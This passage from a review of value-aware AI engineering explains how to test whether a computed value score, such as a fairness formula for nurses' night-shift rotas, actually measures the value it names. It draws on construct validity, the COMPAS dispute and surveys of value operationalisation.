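| Case | Value acquisition | Representation and reasoning | Alignment | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital del Mar | **Doctors supplied criteria, norms and judgements of cases** | **Partial definitions developed with three doctors; none for justice** | Method for designing protocols, not yet tested | Planned |
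| Policies on poverty | Experts classified policies | Simulation of a population | Policies compared in simulation | None reported |
| Firefighter training | **Brigade members helped choose the values** | Scores for each action | Tested in simulation | Sample feedback |
| Social media | Moral values identified in online debates | Analysis of viewpoints | Recommendations planned | None reported |
| Social robots | **Focus group on domestic robots** | Design based on language models, possibly with a formal model | User studies planned | Recognised as a problem |

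## Testing whether the system measures the value it names

Even a tool that doctors used every day would need a separate check on whether its scores measure the values they are named after. Ordinary software tests show whether a program calculates its formula correctly, but not whether a formula called "fairness" measures fairness. Noriega and Plaza list how to validate an interpretation of a value among the field's open research questions. Social scientists have faced the same problem for over fifty years, because they also measure things they can't observe directly, such as ideology and democracy.

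### Where meaning gets lost

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a framework from the social sciences to evaluate generative AI. It separates a broad concept, the explicit definition that researchers choose, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. For value-aware systems, the framework also needs to distinguish the definition from the short name that developers give it, and the measurements from the actions that the system bases on them.

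An invented hospital ward can illustrate the steps. A program there scores how fairly each rota divides the night shifts among the nurses.

| Step | What could go wrong | How the failure shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept to definition | Fairness becomes "equal night work", which leaves out health | Nurses object to what is missing | Ask nurses what fairness requires before showing them a definition |
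| Definition to label | The program stores only the word "fairness" | Users expect different things from the same score | Ask users what a high score means and compare their answers with the definition |
| Label to grounding | The formula treats Saturday nights like Tuesday nights | Obvious cases get the wrong score | Try invented cases and a second formula |
| Grounding to data | The file contains planned shifts, but nurses swap them | Scores don't match the nights people worked | Check a sample of records and change the dates covered |
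| Score to behaviour | A manager improves the records instead of the rota | Scores rise but complaints don't fall | Run a trial and track effects outside the score |

A test at one step can't repair a loss at an earlier one. Even perfect records of who worked which night would not correct a definition that omits health. This matters for value awareness engineering because many of its methods start late in the sequence. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that systems can reason about a value once people agree on what it means in a domain and have a way to compute alignment with it. In their Swiss train study, for example, the researchers, not the travellers, defined comfort.

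The step from definition to label is easy to overlook because nothing seems to happen in it. One remedy is to attach to the label a written definition that people can inspect. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a structured "concept spec" for this purpose and a worksheet of criteria for judging the spec.

### What construct validity means

*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to computer systems. A *construct* is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is. Its *operationalisation* links it to something observable, such as changes in pupils' test scores. In value awareness engineering, the value is the construct and its grounding is the operationalisation.

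A simple model of measurement is:

measured score = true value + error

Random errors, such as small slips in reading a ruler, cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors do not. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men overstated their height more often than women, and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would not remove the error. A researcher can use a better ruler to check height, but no instrument measures the true fairness of a rota. Researchers therefore have to collect several kinds of indirect evidence, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree.

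Stakeholders can supply the first evidence by judging whether the scores look plausible (*face validity*) and whether the grounding covers everything important about the value (*content validity*). Content validity also requires leaving out irrelevant properties and combining the relevant ones correctly. Plausible scores are not enough, since income looks like a reasonable measure of social and economic status but gives a wealthy artist with low earnings too low a score.

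*Convergent validity* is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score from a statistical model despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement can also mislead if the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, but defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, since all of them count false arrests and miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

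Two groundings can disagree even when neither is faulty. The Gini index and the Palma ratio ranked two societies differently because they reflect different ideas of equality. Before comparing two formulas, researchers need to check that both are meant to implement the same definition.

A measure should also distinguish its construct from others, a property called *discriminant validity*. American health programs used software to find the patients with the greatest care needs, and many of these models measured need by cost. People with poor access to care run up lower costs for the same needs, so the software partly measured access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, although large racial health disparities would suggest a higher share. Two scores can legitimately correlate, however, as time and fuel do on the Shanghai roads. The informative cases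 are those in which the two values should diverge, such as the steep short cut.

*Test-retest reliability* means that a measure gives similar results at different times if the construct hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit system had a similar problem measuring income. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by moving the start date and checking whether the result changed.

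*Predictive validity* is a measure's ability to predict something relevant that it doesn't already include. If the formula that researchers are seeking at Hospital del Mar correctly predicted doctors' answers about new patients, that would show it reproduces how doctors judge autonomy. The evidence that it measures autonomy would be stronger if patients whose treatment scored low also complained more often that staff had ignored their wishes. *Hypothesis validity*, which is closely related, is the extent to which the scores support established theories about the construct.

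Jacobs and Wallach also consider *consequential validity*, which concerns the effects of using a measure. Scoring teachers, for example, led some schools to manipulate their results and encouraged teachers to prepare pupils narrowly for tests. A reasonable measure can therefore become worse once people act on it.

### Auditing a fairness score for night shifts

Suppose four nurses on the invented ward share the 28 nights of a four-week rota, eight of them at weekends. The hospital defines fairness as an equal division of night work, and a programmer writes this formula:

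fairness = fewest nights worked by any nurse / most nights worked by any nurse

The program classifies a rota as fair if it scores at least 0.7. For the audit, nine nurses who haven't seen the formula judge whether each of eight rotas is fair, given the circumstances behind it. Scores are in bold where the program's verdict differs from that of most of the nurses.

| Nights per nurse | Circumstances | Nurses who call it fair | First score | Revised score |
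|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | Nothing unusual | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8, 7, 7, 6 | Nothing unusual | 8 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 11, 11, 3, 3 | No reason given | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 12, 8, 4, 4 | The manager's friends work the fewest nights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | One nurse works five weekend nights, the others one each | 1 | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| 10, 9, 9, 0 | The fourth nurse is pregnant and exempt from nights | 8 | **0.00** | 1.00 |
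| 13, 5, 5, 5 | The first nurse asked for eight extra weekday nights | 7 | **0.38** | 1.00 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | One nurse hears about each night shift only a day ahead | 3 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Agreement with the majority | | | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

The first formula agrees with the majority on half the rotas, the same as a program that called every rota fair. But this agreement rate depends heavily on which cases the auditors choose. The formula gets all of the first four rotas right. If nearly every real rota resembled those, it could agree with the nurses 95% of the time and still fail whenever somebody was pregnant. Auditors should therefore report the rates for routine and difficult cases separately.

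The four mistakes come from different steps. The weekend-night mistake comes from the grounding, because the hospital's definition refers to night *work* and the formula counts only nights. The pregnancy mistake comes from the definition itself, which leaves out health. The nurse who wanted extra nights got a bad score partly because the rota file doesn't record requests. The short-notice case raises the broader question of whether fairness includes how the manager treats people as well as how many nights they work. Three of the nine nurses thought the short-notice rota was fair, so the ward would have to discuss this question before a programmer could fix the mistake.

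A revised formula divides the lowest *burden* among nurses who can work nights by the highest. A weekend night counts as two, other nights count as one, and nights that a nurse requested count as zero. In the weekend case, the first nurse's burden is 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 and the others' is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, so the score is 8 / 12 = 0.67. In the other rotas, the nurses divide the weekend nights as evenly as possible. In the pregnancy case, the nurse with ten nights works two at the weekend and the other two nurses work three each. All three have a burden of 12, so the score is 1.

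The new agreement rate of 88% is close to that of the nurses themselves, who match the majority in 64 of their 72 judgements, or 89%. However, the programmer revised the formula to fit these eight rotas, so the rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on others. Suppose the nurses then judge eight new rotas and the program agrees on six, or 75%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 93%. One of the new failures involves a nurse who asked for extra nights after her manager put pressure on her, but the file records only the request.

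The other tests add information that the agreement rate doesn't provide:

- **A second grounding.** One minus the Gini index of the nights also gives a perfect score to the weekend and short-notice rotas. The two formulas agree there because they use the same incomplete data.
- **Separation from another concept.** Doubling everyone's nights leaves the first formula's score unchanged, so it doesn't confuse unfairness with overwork.
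- **Stability.** Suppose the nurses each work a week of nights in the order A, B, C, D, D, C, B, A. The first formula gives 1 for the four weeks that start in week 1 and 0 for those that start in week 3, when C and D do all the nights. The schedule is the same, so the program should use an eight-week period.
- **Effects of use.** A manager with a rota of 11, 11, 3 and 3 nights could record eight weekday nights for each of the first two nurses as requests. The revised score would rise from 0.38 to 1 without a change in anyone's shifts.

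The last result shows that counting requests made the formula fairer to the nurse who wanted extra nights, but also gave managers a way to cheat. The ward would need nurses to confirm their own requests, and even that would not reveal whether they had been pressured into making them.

Invented cases like these take little effort and can reveal mistakes such as uHelp's reversed ratio. Finding out whether a score predicts complaints, resignations or requests to change wards requires months of real use.

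### How wide the gap is in practice

Much of the difficulty arises because professions mean different things by the same word, such as "fairness". *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) draws on research in law, philosophy, social science and quantitative fields. Lawyers ask whether a decision treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, whether a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately, and whether people can challenge the evidence against them. Social scientists examine how institutions and power shaped the opportunities people had before the decision. Computer scientists often compare statistics across groups, which captures little of what lawyers or social scientists examine.

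The dispute over COMPAS shows how this causes confusion. Journalists found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true, as an invented example with 100 people in each group shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
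| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, later rearrested | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Not rearrested, but rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk rating is right 80% of the time in each group, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to get one. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, a realistic program generally can't make both rates equal across the groups. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is rather than how to measure it, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

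In *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021) looked at the later stages of development. They analysed 51 published methods for building values into software, some of which cover more than one activity.

| Activity | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gathering requirements | 33 |
| Design | 15 |
| Writing the code | 5 |
| Testing | 8 |
| Organising the team | 9 |

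Researchers have many ways to find out what people value, but far fewer to check whether software conforms to those values. Only 14 methods come with a tool, and 28 of the 32 methods intended for values in general have none. Shahin and colleagues call metrics for individual values "virtually non-existent" and cite research finding that the link between values in the design and values in the code is often lost.

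The survey behind these figures covers work published up to 2020 and excludes technical research on security and privacy, as well as most research on fairness in machine learning, where metrics are common. Value awareness engineers have since written many formulas for values, so the shortage of metrics is less severe now. They have rarely tested those formulas against stakeholders' judgements, though the Hospital del Mar study is designed to do so.

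*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a later review of research on value-aligned agents, found similar problems with definitions. The reviewers examined 172 papers, 85 of them in full. They report that definitions of value alignment are diverse and often shallow, and that developers may interpret the same value inconsistently. They looked for papers that tried to define value alignment, but cite three that give no definition. Their database search ended in November 2023. One person coded all the papers, so another reader might have grouped the themes differently.

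Some newer tools do check the later steps. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning values into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Software then checks whether the rules are well formed and whether any conflict, so that people can negotiate before the system is built. The paper demonstrates the method on a network of medical body sensors, where the check could reveal that a privacy rule forbids an alert that a safety rule requires, but not that both rules miss what patients mean by privacy.

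Another obstacle is that the necessary knowledge is split among different people. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Gogoll gives the example of a developer who knows that a temporary store keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer sees this as a technical compromise. Someone who knows the users might see it as a privacy violation, but doesn't know the store exists. In another example, a data engineer adds location data to an insurance program, and customers' risk scores then reflect the demographic make-up of their neighbourhoods. A common test for discrimination is to change a customer's recorded race and check whether the result changes. That test would miss the problem because the address stays the same, but comparing results between racial groups could catch it.

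Gogoll identifies three causes: knowledge is scattered, developers don't recognise its ethical significance, and colleagues discount a developer's opinion on ethics. According to Gogoll, workshops with stakeholders are necessary but address only the first cause. This argument is theoretical, supported by earlier studies of technology companies, and Gogoll doesn't measure how often each cause is responsible. *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021) provides some evidence for the second cause. It found that software practitioners were familiar with only a few values, such as security and accessibility, and that other values became "nice to have". Experts outside engineering also contribute to the problem. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) observes that ethicists and legal scholars are good at finding moral hazards but can't always state their expectations in a form engineers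 can use.

Judging concrete cases avoids part of this difficulty. The nurses in the audit didn't have to read a formula or define fairness, and the programmer didn't have to guess what they would say. But somebody has to think of the right cases, and nurses and programmers should do this together, because a nurse may not know that the rota file ignores swaps and a programmer may not know that weekend nights cause resentment.

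### Should a contested value become a formula?

One position is that computing a value always leaves something out, and that this can be acceptable. Noriega and Plaza base their approach on the Objective Stance: the state of the world is observable, and people can judge from it how well a value is satisfied. A program could not evaluate anything without some assumption like this. Even measuring height requires decisions about shoes, hair and people who use wheelchairs, but height is still measurable. Jacobs and Wallach accept that researchers can measure contested concepts if they state which understanding they have chosen.

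People who decide without a formula also lose information. A ward manager who relies on intuition may forget who worked last Christmas or favour friends without noticing. A program's mistakes should therefore be compared with the mistakes people would otherwise make, which the invented audit did not measure.

The weakness of this position is that the loss may fall mainly on certain people. The health software's error, for example, particularly disadvantaged patients with poor access to care. An overall agreement rate can hide this, so developers need to check whom the mistakes harm before calling them acceptable. Legitimacy, which the tax simulation left out, also fits the Objective Stance poorly unless the program counts how the ward reached its decision as part of the state of the world.

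The opposite position is that contested values should not be fixed in a formula at all. Mulligan and colleagues advise against rigid definitions of fairness and show how easily a program can satisfy one while still treating people unfairly. Suppose a company assesses male applicants and accepts 80% of them, but accepts women by a lottery that gives each an 80% chance. Equal acceptance rates satisfy demographic parity, a standard fairness criterion, even though the company ignores every woman's qualifications. Jacobs and Wallach also object on political grounds that presenting a dispute about values as mathematics makes it less accessible to the people it affects.

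Yet the ward needs a rota whether or not anyone writes a formula. If the manager's idea of fairness stays unwritten, the nurses can't inspect it or show that it counts weekends wrongly. Wallach and colleagues suggest that stakeholders discuss the definition in ordinary language, and that specialists separately examine whether the instruments measure what it describes. The nurses can then argue about weekends and short notice without having to criticise code.

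Developers can also make groundings revisable. Osman and d'Inverno designed their taxonomies so that a community can change what fairness means, as the uHelp communities did. McKinlay and colleagues go further and define value alignment as an ongoing process. Wallach and colleagues recommend testing validity again whenever someone uses a measure in a new context. For example, a ward with eight nurses and twelve-hour shifts should test the revised formula again before adopting it.

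Revising the formula creates two problems. Scores from before and after a change are no longer comparable, and a manager could alter the formula to make an unpopular rota look fair. Keeping the judged cases helps with both. The hospital can score them under both versions, publish the differences and require the nurses' agreement to any change. It also needs to collect new judgements from time to time, because the nurses' views may change.

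VALAWAI's rule that only humans may decide on a value system is another safeguard, but it is too narrow if it covers only the choice of values and their weights. Counting a weekend night as two is also a decision about fairness, even though it looks like a technical detail. The people affected should also decide on the grounding.

Formulas are easier to defend as warnings than as definitions. Mulligan and colleagues suggest treating mathematical criteria as tests for particular kinds of unfairness, since meeting them doesn't prove that a system is fair. On the ward, the manager could be required to explain the rota to the nurses if it scored below 0.7. A nurse who heard about her shifts only a day ahead could still object to a rota that scored above 0.7, because the score wouldn't certify it as fair.
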